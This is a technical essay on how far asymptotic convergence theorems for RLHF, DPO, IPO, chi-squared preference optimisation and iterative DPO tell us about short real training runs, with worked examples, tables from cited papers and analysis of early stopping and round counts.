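# What asymptotic guarantees tell us about few-step alignment training in practice

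## What an asymptotic guarantee promises, and how many rounds alignment training runs

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that can already predict text so that its answers match what people want. Researchers often publish an alignment method with a theorem about its eventual result. The theorem is typically an asymptotic guarantee, which describes the result as data, optimisation steps or training rounds grow without bound. Developers stop long before that. Published pipelines that repeat the cycle of collecting preferences and training on them do so two to six times, and some pipelines go through it only once. Whether the theorem is relevant to a model after three rounds depends on details that abstracts rarely include, mainly the constants in the convergence rate and the assumptions about what the model can represent.

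### The objective behind most of the theorems

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and an optimiser then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

The theory treats the language model as a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate example answers. An annotator creates a preference pair by marking the better of two responses to the same prompt.

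Most of this work turns pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Under this model, every response has a hidden reward r, and the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B for the same prompt, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model is a network that developers fit to the pairs by making the observed choices as probable as possible. However, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that a population's preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. Methods for that case are designed to find a Nash policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

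With a reward in hand, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far π has moved from the reference, and β sets how much that movement costs. If π can be any distribution at all, the best policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the optimum. If training stops before the policy reaches π*, the objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from π*.

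Suppose π_ref gives A and B equal probability. At β = 1, π* picks A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.1 it picks A 98% of the time, and at β = 0.01 the odds for A are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. A small β puts the theoretical optimum very far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to train the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

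### Three limits with three different endpoints

People sometimes say that a method "converges" without saying which quantity goes to infinity. It can be the number of labels, optimisation steps or rounds, and an example with just two answers, A and B, is enough to show that the result depends on which one it is.

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the observed share of votes for A approaches 60% as more people compare them. The typical error after n labels is √(0.24/n), which is 15 percentage points with ten labels and 1.5 with a thousand. The share approaches 60% only if votes are recorded correctly. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in popular preference datasets such as HH-RLHF are noise. If annotators recorded a quarter of their votes the wrong way round, the observed share would approach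 55% instead.

Suppose the data is fixed at ten votes, seven of them for A. After five steps of gradient descent on its loss, starting from a gap of zero with a step size of 1, the reward model predicts 65% for A. With more steps, the prediction approaches 70%. It will never settle at 60%, because the loss contains only those ten votes.

Suppose the developer knows the true reward gap and, in each round, solves the KL-penalised objective exactly at β = 1, then uses the solution as the reference policy for the next round. Each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. The policy picks A 60% of the time after one round, 77% after three and 92% after six. This share approaches 100% as the rounds continue, although 40% of people prefer B.

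Theorems about rounds usually assume the other two limits as well, so that each round is solved perfectly with as much data as it needs. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier methods for this assumption. In practice, a developer takes a small number of gradient steps on each round's loss, and the remaining error carries into the next round. A run of three rounds therefore departs from the theorem's assumptions in how well each round is solved, as well as in the number of rounds.

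### Rates and constants

We can't infer anything about the error after any finite number of rounds T from a limit alone, because changing the first million terms of a convergent sequence doesn't change its limit. A finite-time bound is more useful because it caps the error after T rounds. For example, the cap might be 2/√T, where the error is a difference between two win rates and so cannot exceed 1. This bound is vacuous until T passes 4, because a cap of 1 or more rules nothing out. The cap is 0.82 at six rounds and doesn't fall to 0.1 until T = 400.

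Theorists tend to prefer linear convergence, in which each update shrinks the error by a fixed factor, to a rate like 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. When T is small, the size of that factor matters more than the shape of the curve. Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of (1 − ηβ)^T for their method, where η is the learning rate. With ηβ = 0.1, six updates leave 53% of the initial error and 22 leave a tenth. With ηβ = 0.001, six updates leave 99.4%, and reaching a tenth takes about 2,300 updates, several times as many as the asymptotically slower rate 2/√T needs.

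Published rates also omit constants by convention. The notation Zhou and colleagues use drops powers of a logarithm that includes |Y|, the number of possible responses. For answers of 1,000 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 100,000, log|Y| is about 11,500. A bound of the form √(log|Y|/T), which is common in this kind of theory, would be vacuous until T passed 11,500. Proofs can sometimes replace log|Y| with the KL divergence between the target and the starting policy, which may be far smaller, but calculating the bound then requires knowing that divergence. Some guarantees come with no rate. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of game-based methods lists one method's convergence to the unpenalised Nash policy only as "asymptotically", with no limit on the number of iterations.

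A method with a vacuous bound may still do very well after three rounds, because the bound describes the worst case and the method may work for reasons the proof does not cover. The evidence for the method then comes from the experiment, and the theorem adds little.

Im and Li prove a guarantee directly for short runs of DPO and related losses. They analyse training only while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value, reasoning that developers limit the number of fine-tuning steps to avoid overfitting. Given enough data and not too many wrong labels, the chance that the model ranks a new pair wrongly is at most c·exp(−dγ²/(5(2+γ))), where d is the dimension of the model's internal representation and γ measures how tightly the examples cluster. The usefulness of this bound again depends on the constants. At d = 4,096, the figure for Llama, the bound is 0.02c for γ = 0.1 and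 0.37c for γ = 0.05, and the informal statement of the theorem does not specify c. The result also concerns ranking two answers, which is easier than writing a good one.

### What the proofs assume about the model

The formula for π* describes a distribution, but a particular network may have no setting of its weights that produces it. The assumption that such a setting exists is called realisability. Many proofs make the stronger tabular assumption, which gives every response to every prompt its own adjustable parameter, so training can raise the score of one response without changing the others. With the vocabulary and answer length above, the table would need 10^5,000 entries for each prompt. A real network uses the same few billion weights for all responses, so raising one response's score also shifts the scores of others. Zhou and colleagues concede that most RLHF algorithms start from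 the tabular case and that extending them to neural networks inevitably introduces mismatches.

Guarantees also differ in which policy they cover. The last iterate is the policy from the final round, the one developers deploy. The average iterate is a mixture of the policies from all rounds, which answers by picking a round at random and using that round's model. Several guarantees for self-play hold only for the average, which can converge while the last policy keeps cycling. Zhou and colleagues regard using the average as prohibitive because it means storing and running every past model. That seems overstated for three rounds, since a server could hold three models and pick one for each conversation. But a bound on the average is also weakest when there are so few rounds.

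### How many rounds developers run

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe a round as sampling pairs of responses from the current policy, labelling them, training a reward model on the labels, and optimising the policy against it. A gradient step is a single update of a model's weights, and one round contains many. Their experiment ran only four rounds, but each had 6,000 steps of policy optimisation.

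Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) went through five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as new batches of human comparisons came in. The earlier versions relied on rejection sampling, in which developers draw many answers to a prompt, keep the one with the highest reward and fine-tune on it. The developers later added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration used 512 answers in mini-batches of 64, so it took eight gradient steps, and a full run took 1,600 to 3,200. For the smaller models β was 0.01, the value at which A beat B by 4 × 10¹⁷ to one, though the comparison is only rough because Llama 2's developers rescaled their rewards. They used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. They did not intend the run to reach π*, and there is little reason to think it came close.

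*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with newly collected preference annotations. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes one stage of DPO on a fixed dataset, followed by two on responses from the latest model. Research papers report similar numbers of rounds. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) divides its prompts into three sets for three rounds. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of other models, runs two rounds of DPO and uses the model from the first round as the reference for the second. This procedure matches the example with A and B when T = 2, except that it does not find the exact solutions.

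Among more recent pipelines, *Command A* (2025) still alternates between preference training on fixed data and on fresh samples. But much current reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs code the model wrote. No one has to label the samples, so generating and scoring new ones takes only computation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single reinforcement learning run for each of the two models it releases. The developers trained no reward model, because a program could check the answer to every prompt and noise in a reward model might have obscured the training signal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also drops the usual scalar reward models. The developers train specialists by reinforcement learning, with the model itself grading tasks that are hard to check, and then train one student model to match more than ten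 of these specialists, using the student's own samples.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the fullest account of an open pipeline. It has one pass of DPO over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, followed by one reinforcement learning run. They tune the length of the DPO stage because performance peaks and then falls with further training, so they deliberately avoid the full optimisation of the loss that a DPO theorem would require. In reinforcement learning, more training helped. After the first release they continued their best run for another 21 days, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

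Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage, as several other groups have done, and report that this did not cause overoptimisation. Without the penalty, the optimum is any policy that always gives a top-scoring answer, and it does not depend on π_ref. Anything the finished model keeps from the starting model must then be due to the limits on each update and to training having stopped. Ettinger and colleagues call the theory of post-training "less developed", particularly for reinforcement learning, and chose their settings by running many experiments.

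The longest run with detailed figures is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained on verifiable rewards alone, took 10,400 gradient steps. The developers drew 8,192 fresh responses for every 16 steps, or 650 batches in total, and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1 itself alternates fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes this as one pipeline run twice. Its second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps but used rewards from a preference model only in the last 400, which amount to 25 fresh batches if the sampling schedule stayed the same. Using those rewards for more steps could lead to reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

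| Training run | Rounds | Batches of fresh samples | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, one PPO run | part of 1 | 200–400 | 1,600–3,200 |
| Ettinger and colleagues, DPO | 1 | none | about 1,200–2,000 |
| Ettinger and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 1 | 450–2,000 | 750–2,000 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 1 | 650 | 10,400 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, steps with preference rewards | part of 1 | about 25 | 400 |

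Smaller models can get long runs too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes retraining a one-billion-parameter model from the earlier OLMo 2 family. It lists 2,905 updates for the single pass of DPO and 2,604 for each of two reinforcement learning stages.

So "few-step" is a fair description of how often developers collect new preference data, but a poor one of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The choice of column can determine whether a theorem's bound is informative. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the bound 2/√T is vacuous if T counts rounds, 0.08 if it counts batches of fresh samples, and 0.02 if it counts gradient steps. A developer can't simply choose the count that gives the smallest bound, because T must match what the theorem counts. If T counts exact solutions of the KL-penalised objective, a single gradient step does not qualify as one. If the theorem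 concerns individual updates, as in the work of Zhou and colleagues, T can be the number of gradient steps, provided the tabular assumption does no harm.

How much a theorem tells us about a short run depends on what goes to infinity, what the proof assumes, what the limit is, and how fast the procedure approaches it. For the KL-penalised objective, labels and optimisation go to infinity while the number of rounds stays at one. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a model that can represent π*. The limit is π*, the reference policy reweighted by reward, which at small β may be nothing like the policy that a few hundred updates produce. The formula contains no T, so it doesn't show how fast training approaches π*, and a developer who wants to know how close 400 updates came has to measure it.

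## Direct preference optimisation on a fixed dataset

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO. The developer collects preference pairs once and trains the policy on them much like a classifier, usually for a single pass through the data. With unlimited data, DPO should arrive at the same policy as RLHF. In practice, its results often get worse when training continues towards the minimum of its loss.

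### The loss and the equivalence claim

Solving the closed form for the reward gave r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, and let h be the log-ratio gap between them:

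h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The quantity h is the amount, in nats, by which training has shifted the log-odds towards the preferred response y_w. When π = π*, βh equals the reward difference, so σ(βh) is the share of people who prefer y_w. DPO treats σ(βh) as a prediction of that share for any policy π, and adjusts π to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. The loss for one pair is −log σ(βh). Training starts at the reference policy, where h = 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

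Each gradient step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of σ(−βh). The weight is 1/2 at the start. It approaches 0 for pairs that the policy puts in the right order by a wide margin, and 1 for pairs that it puts in the wrong order by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" also proves that fitting a policy directly to preferences loses no generality compared with fitting a reward. Any Bradley–Terry reward can be written as β·log(π/π_ref) for some π, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Since DPO is maximum likelihood for a Bradley–Terry model, the usual consistency results apply. As the number of labels grows, its minimiser approaches π*, the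 policy RLHF would reach with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser.

The claim that DPO recovers the optimal policy π* assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and realisability. It also requires that the preference pairs include the responses π* would give (coverage) and that the optimiser finds the minimum of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues give no convergence rate.

The experiments in the DPO paper already departed from the conditions behind its theoretical guarantees. For summarisation, the preference pairs came from a different fine-tuned model than π_ref. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries still beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a test on film reviews, a classifier always labelled the more positive text as preferred, so the labels had no randomness and no finite Bradley–Terry reward could match them. DPO still achieved the best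 trade-off between reward and KL divergence. However, each run was scored every 100 steps, so the comparison includes many policies from the middle of training.

### One label per pair

If 70% of people prefer one response to another, the reward difference is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so at β = 0.1 the gap h should settle at 0.847/0.1, or about 8.5 nats. The loss is lowest at this value if the dataset contains a great many labels for this pair.

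Preference datasets rarely have more than one label per pair. The Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used has about 170,000 conversations, each ending in one pair with one label. The loss for a single label is −log σ(βh), where h is the chosen response's log-probability ratio to the reference model minus the rejected response's. For any positive β, this loss keeps falling towards zero as h grows, so it has no minimum at a finite h. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the true preference for one response is 80%, but the few available labels all favour it. The best policy on that data gives the other response a probability of zero, however large the KL penalty.

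Collecting more labels per pair helps slowly. If the true preference is 70%, five labels all agree with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%, and the pairs where they do still diverge. With ten labels the figure is 2.8%. For a pair on which 95% of people agree, five labels are unanimous 77% of the time. With five labels, even the pairs that have finite minima have them at the wrong value. A 4–1 split puts the minimum at 13.9 nats and a 3–2 split puts it at 4.1.

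A network doesn't have a separate parameter for each pair. Similar pairs act on the same weights, so they work somewhat like repeated labels, and enough of them make the minimum finite, as the consistency result requires. But a model with billions of weights can often fit a hundred thousand labels individually, including the wrong ones, and then the minimum is at infinity again. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF, which unlike DPO trains a separate reward model, suffers less from this because developers regularise that model and leave it underfitted.

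### Where the probability goes

The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 nats and that of the rejected response by 20. Then h = 10, and at β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the preferred response has become about 22,000 times less likely. Several groups have observed both probabilities falling during real DPO runs. Since probabilities add up to one, the lost probability has gone to responses that are not in the data.

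Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct an example that can be worked out by hand. With ten preference pairs, their example has four possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.5 |
| Poor | 40% | 0 |
| Rare and excellent | 5% | 1 |
| Rare and worthless | 5% | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the rare answers is excellent and the other worthless, but not which. The ten pairs contain twenty sampled answers, and with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, neither rare answer is among them. The learner then can't tell from the data which one is excellent, and may guess wrong.

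If it does, the DPO solution at β = 0.1 gives the worthless answer 94% of the time. The plain answer, the best one in the data, falls from 50% to 6%, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The loss does not reflect this decline, because DPO has fitted the training pairs perfectly. The gap between the plain and poor answers is exactly 5 nats, the correct value for their rewards.

A larger β would limit the damage, but it would also keep the policy close to the reference when the learner guesses right. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the example to prove that no β gives DPO a good compromise. They also show that adding a supervised loss to keep probability on the reference model's answers, a common remedy, fails in the same example. Sampling from the new policy would expose the mistake at once, which is one reason developers repeat DPO on fresh samples.

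The number of labels DPO needs grows as coverage of the worst-covered policy in its model class gets worse. If rewards span a range of 1 and β = 0.1, a class that includes π* must allow policies that make a response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than π_ref does. At β = 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰⁰. Huang and colleagues conclude that the resulting guarantees are vacuous at the small values of β needed for DPO's target to be good.

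### Training until the loss converges

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a normal, tuned DPO run with one that continued until the training loss stopped falling. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, sampled five responses to each prompt from it, and used a ranking model to pick the best and worst as a pair. The normal run made one pass over this data at β = 0.01. They ran the same comparison for SimPO, a variant that drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended requests on which a judge model compares the answers with those of a version of GPT-4.

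| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | 21.4 |
| DPO, tuned | 41.7 | 30.4 |
| DPO, at convergence | 30.7 | 17.9 |
| SimPO, tuned | 39.8 | 28.7 |
| SimPO, at convergence | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Training DPO to convergence erased the entire gain on AlpacaEval 2 and left the model worse on Arena-Hard than before training. SimPO's performance fell much further, perhaps because its loss has no reference policy. Zhu and colleagues add that the best DPO settings barely reduce the training loss. That fits the arithmetic above, since at β = 0.01 a 70% preference requires a gap of 85 nats, and a short run at a low learning rate may not come close to reaching it.

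This comparison uses one model and one source of labels, and it promotes the researchers' own method. TGDPO weights each token by a reward from an earlier DPO model, and it scores 43.9 and 34.3 at convergence. But its loss levels off within a single pass over the data, or after 50 to 60 steps at stronger settings. A short TGDPO run is therefore being compared with a longer DPO run, and we can't infer that TGDPO would keep its scores if trained for as long. The damage to DPO and SimPO is still large enough to be credible despite these limitations.

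### A bounded target

Azar and colleagues propose changing what the policy maximises. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred, which are infinite when everyone agrees. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the plain probability of being preferred to a response from a fixed policy, minus the same KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always retains some force. For recorded pairs, the loss becomes

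(h − 1/(2β))²

and at β = 0.1 the target for a single label is a gap of 5 nats. When people disagree about a pair, the squared errors average out at a smaller gap. The table compares the two losses for five labels on a pair with a true preference of 70%.

| Votes for and against | Probability | DPO's best gap (nats) | IPO's best gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 16.8% | infinite | 5 |
| 4–1 | 36.0% | 13.9 | 3 |
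| 3–2 | 30.9% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 13.2% | −4.1 | −1 |
| 1–4 | 2.8% | −13.9 | −3 |
| 0–5 | 0.2% | minus infinity | −5 |
| Unlimited labels | | 8.5 | 2 |

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has only one minimum, local or global, if the pairs come from a policy that can produce the same responses as π_ref. The proof doesn't assume Bradley–Terry preferences. However, IPO doesn't converge to the RLHF policy π*. With unlimited labels and two equally likely responses, the IPO policy gives the preferred one 88% of the time, while DPO at the same β gives it 99.98% of the time.

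With one label per pair, IPO sets the same target whether the preferred response is much better or only slightly better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this and instead strengthens the training signal on pairs with a small true difference and weakens it on pairs with a large one. IPO's bounded target may also be too small to change which response the model favours. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if π_ref favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. At β = 0.1 this threshold is 5 nats, which is a small difference for responses of several hundred tokens.

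The tests in the IPO paper used small bandit problems, in which the policy chooses among a few actions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, summarises them as showing that DPO can overfit where IPO does not. This confirms the arithmetic but is limited evidence about language models. IPO also does not solve the coverage problem, since its loss still depends only on the gap and both probabilities can fall together.

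### A penalty that tracks coverage

Huang and colleagues address coverage directly with χ² preference optimisation (χPO), which replaces each log-ratio log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The added ratio is small for responses that have become less likely, so the loss behaves much like DPO's, but it dominates for responses that have become far more likely, and further increases are heavily penalised. The underlying objective keeps the usual KL penalty and adds one on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability.

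At β = 0.1, a response can become about 11 times more likely under the new optimum, up to a constant, compared with 22,000 times under the KL penalty. In the four-answer example, with the same wrong guess, χPO gives the plain answer 72% of the time and the worthless one 26%. The average true reward rises from 0.30 to 0.36, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.03.

The accompanying theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy, and the error depends on how well the data covers that one policy. For a suitable β, the shortfall in reward is at most a constant times

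V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, V bounds the reward differences that the policies can express, n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. For a policy that always gives one particular answer, C is one divided by that answer's reference probability, which is 2 for the plain answer and 20 for the excellent one. The theorem still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, realisability and an exact minimiser.

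This is a finite-sample bound, which DPO lacks, but at realistic sizes it is too large to be useful. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has log|Π| of about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With R = 1, V = 2, C = 2 and 100,000 pairs, and leaving out the unknown constant, the bound is about 7,000, even though rewards lie between 0 and 1. It drops below 1 at around five trillion pairs. Counting every setting of the weights is crude, because fine-tuning explores far fewer. Even so, the theorem only gives developers a reason to expect χPO to degrade less than DPO, and experiments have to establish how much less.

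Huang and colleagues ran preliminary tests on summaries of Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
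| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

At the usual setting of one pass with β = 0.05, the difference between DPO and χPO is too small to distinguish from noise. A difference appears when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, as the theory suggests. DPO peaked after about half a pass. But χPO also lost more than eight points between two and four passes at β = 0.05, so it widens the range of safe stopping points, but the choice of stopping point still matters.

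### What early stopping does

Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to curb the overfitting. A model with one free parameter per pair gives a first answer about what early stopping can achieve. With β = 0.1, one label, and plain gradient descent on h with a step size of 1, the gap passes 8.5 nats, the right value for a 70% preference, at about step 218. It doubles by step 614 and triples by step 1,424, so the drift to infinity is slow and a developer has plenty of time to stop.

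The gap grows at the same speed for every pair. Under π*, it is 2 nats for a 55% preference, which training reaches at step 42, and 22 nats for a 90% preference, which training reaches at step 1,020, so no stopping time suits both. A pair whose only label went against the majority moves the wrong way from the start. If the developer stops at step 218, every pair has a gap of 8.5 nats in the direction of its label, which is what IPO would produce with a different constant. In this model, early stopping keeps the policy finite but doesn't bring it to π*.

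Early stopping is much more useful in a real network because the pairs share parameters. At the start every pair has a weight of 1/2, so the first updates follow the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, and wrong labels largely cancel out. Later, the pairs that the policy gets wrong have larger weights. A mislabelled pair with βh = −3 has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the 0.05 of a pair with βh = 3. Longer training therefore increasingly fits the labels that disagree with the general pattern.

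Im and Li turn the favourable early phase into a theorem. Their bound on the chance of misranking a new pair holds for training times up to a multiple of 1/β², and it tolerates wrong labels up to a rate of

1/2 − O(((2+γ)/γ)·√(log N/N))

where N is the number of labels and γ again measures how tightly the examples cluster. If the hidden constant is 1 and γ = 0.1, tolerating 25% wrong labels takes about 80,000 labels. With 10,000 labels the formula allows no errors at all. The setting is narrow: each response is a single token, and the model's internal representations cluster around two directions, one for each answer. A correct ranking means only that h is positive, so the theorem doesn't rule out probability leaking to other responses.

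The proof covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is zero once the gap is large enough. For smooth losses such as DPO and IPO, it mainly requires the loss to slope downwards at h = 0 and have bounded curvature. It doesn't depend on where the loss reaches its minimum, or on whether it has one. Im and Li fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for two passes on statements about AI behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With all three losses, accuracy on new statements held up well under moderate noise when the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and fell sooner when they were close together.

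Very short runs can work when all the labels favour the same trait. Hong, Liu and colleagues trained a reasoning model to give shorter answers by pairing the shortest response to each question with the longest (*Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, 2025). With a loss related to DPO's, 50 steps on about 800 samples cut the average length by more than half. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original or improved slightly.

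The equivalence theorem concerns the minimiser, so it doesn't cover a run that stops early, yet on ordinary data with one label per pair, early stopping is much of the reason DPO works. The derivation explains the form of the loss but not the policy that a tuned run produces, which depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. In a run that ends long before the penalty and the reward balance, β is one of several settings that determine how far the policy moves, and developers choose them together by trial and error.

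## Repeating preference optimisation on fresh samples

DPO on a fixed dataset compares only responses collected before training began. Iterative DPO collects new pairs from the policy as it changes, often for about three rounds. In theory, this should work because fresh samples are more informative than old ones and because each round should bring the policy closer to its target. Experiments support the first reason much better than the second, partly because one common version of the method has a target that few developers would choose.

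### The steps of a round and the choice of reference

Each round starts with a batch of prompts, usually ones not used in earlier rounds. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t, then uses a reward model or a judge model to pick the best and worst as a pair. A pass of DPO over these pairs produces π_{t+1}, which generates the responses for the next round.

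Some developers use the original policy π_0 in every round as the reference policy in the DPO loss, while others switch to the latest policy π_t. This choice determines which policy the procedure ends up with.

Suppose the reward r stays fixed and every round finds the exact optimum at the same β. If π_0 remains the reference, the optimum is proportional to π_0·exp(r/β) each time, so the first round reaches it and later rounds change nothing. If the latest policy becomes the reference, the rewards accumulate:

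π_1 ∝ π_0·exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1·exp(r/β) ∝ π_0·exp(2r/β)

π_T ∝ π_0·exp(T·r/β)

In theory, T rounds with penalty β give the same policy as one round with penalty β/T. A developer who reports β = 0.1 and runs three rounds has therefore used a penalty of about 0.033.

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, so 52.5% of people prefer the better one. At β = 0.1, each round with a moving reference multiplies the odds of the better response by e. The policy gives that response 73% of the time after one round, 95% after three and 99.8% after six, and in the limit it gives only the top-scored response. With a fixed reference, the policy gives the better response 73% of the time however many rounds are run.

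A single response would take many rounds to approach this limit. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average log-probability of about −108 nats for the preferred answers among those sampled from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. If such a response outscored every other by 0.1, its log-odds would rise by 1 nat per round, and it would take 108 rounds to reach a probability of 50%. A trait that half of all responses share can spread much faster. If long answers score 0.1 higher than short ones and the scores do not otherwise differ, three rounds raise the share of long answers from 50% to 95%. A short run is therefore unlikely to collapse onto one response, but it could make a slightly favoured trait almost universal.

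Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, derive the same formula and call the moving reference flawed, because the policy no longer reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another. Someone who only wants the highest expected reward would not object, at least if the reward model were perfect.

### A contraction result and its target

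Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove a result about iterative DPO that seems to contradict this. They too assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a moving reference and exact rounds, but they conclude that the policy approaches a target π* that is proportional to exp(r):

KL(π*‖π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π*‖π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k)

In the two-response example, this π* gives the better response 52.5% of the time. Iterative DPO overshoots this rate in the first round. The divergence KL(π*‖π_k) starts at 0.001 and rises to 0.096 after one round and 0.78 after three, so the inequality fails.

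The discrepancy comes from one step in the proof, which relies on π* having the highest expected reward of any policy. Only a policy that always gives the top-scored response meets this condition. With that policy as the target, the inequality holds, and the divergence in the example falls from 0.69 to 0.31 after one round and 0.05 after three. For the target proportional to exp(r) and a uniform starting policy, the inequality holds only while the number of rounds is at most β. At β = 10 it holds for ten rounds, but at any β below 1 it fails in the first round.

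With the target corrected, the proposition matches the derivation above. A developer still can't use it to work out how many rounds to run, because it proves that the divergence shrinks but not by what fraction.

### How fresh samples improve coverage

A second round can help because real batches are finite. An exact round with a fixed reference would reach the optimum at once. In the four-answer example, a wrong estimate for the rare answers led DPO to a policy that gives the worthless one 94% of the time. If the developer draws ten new pairs from that policy, there is about a 70% chance that at least one compares the worthless answer with a different one, which provides data that can correct the mistake.

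Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about DPO with a fixed reference. Each round uses n new pairs from the current policy and minimises the loss exactly. The policies have the form π_0·exp(θ·φ), where φ lists d fixed features of a response and θ is a vector of adjustable weights with norm at most R. The theorem assumes realisability, Bradley–Terry preferences and features that vary in every direction under the best policy.

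Coverage is the variance of the features under the best policy divided by their variance under the policy that supplies the samples, taken in the direction where this ratio is largest. C(r) is the largest coverage among sampling policies whose weights lie within distance r of the best policy's weights. It equals 1 when r = 0 and can be as large as e^(2r). Kim and colleagues also need a mild condition on how C(r) grows.

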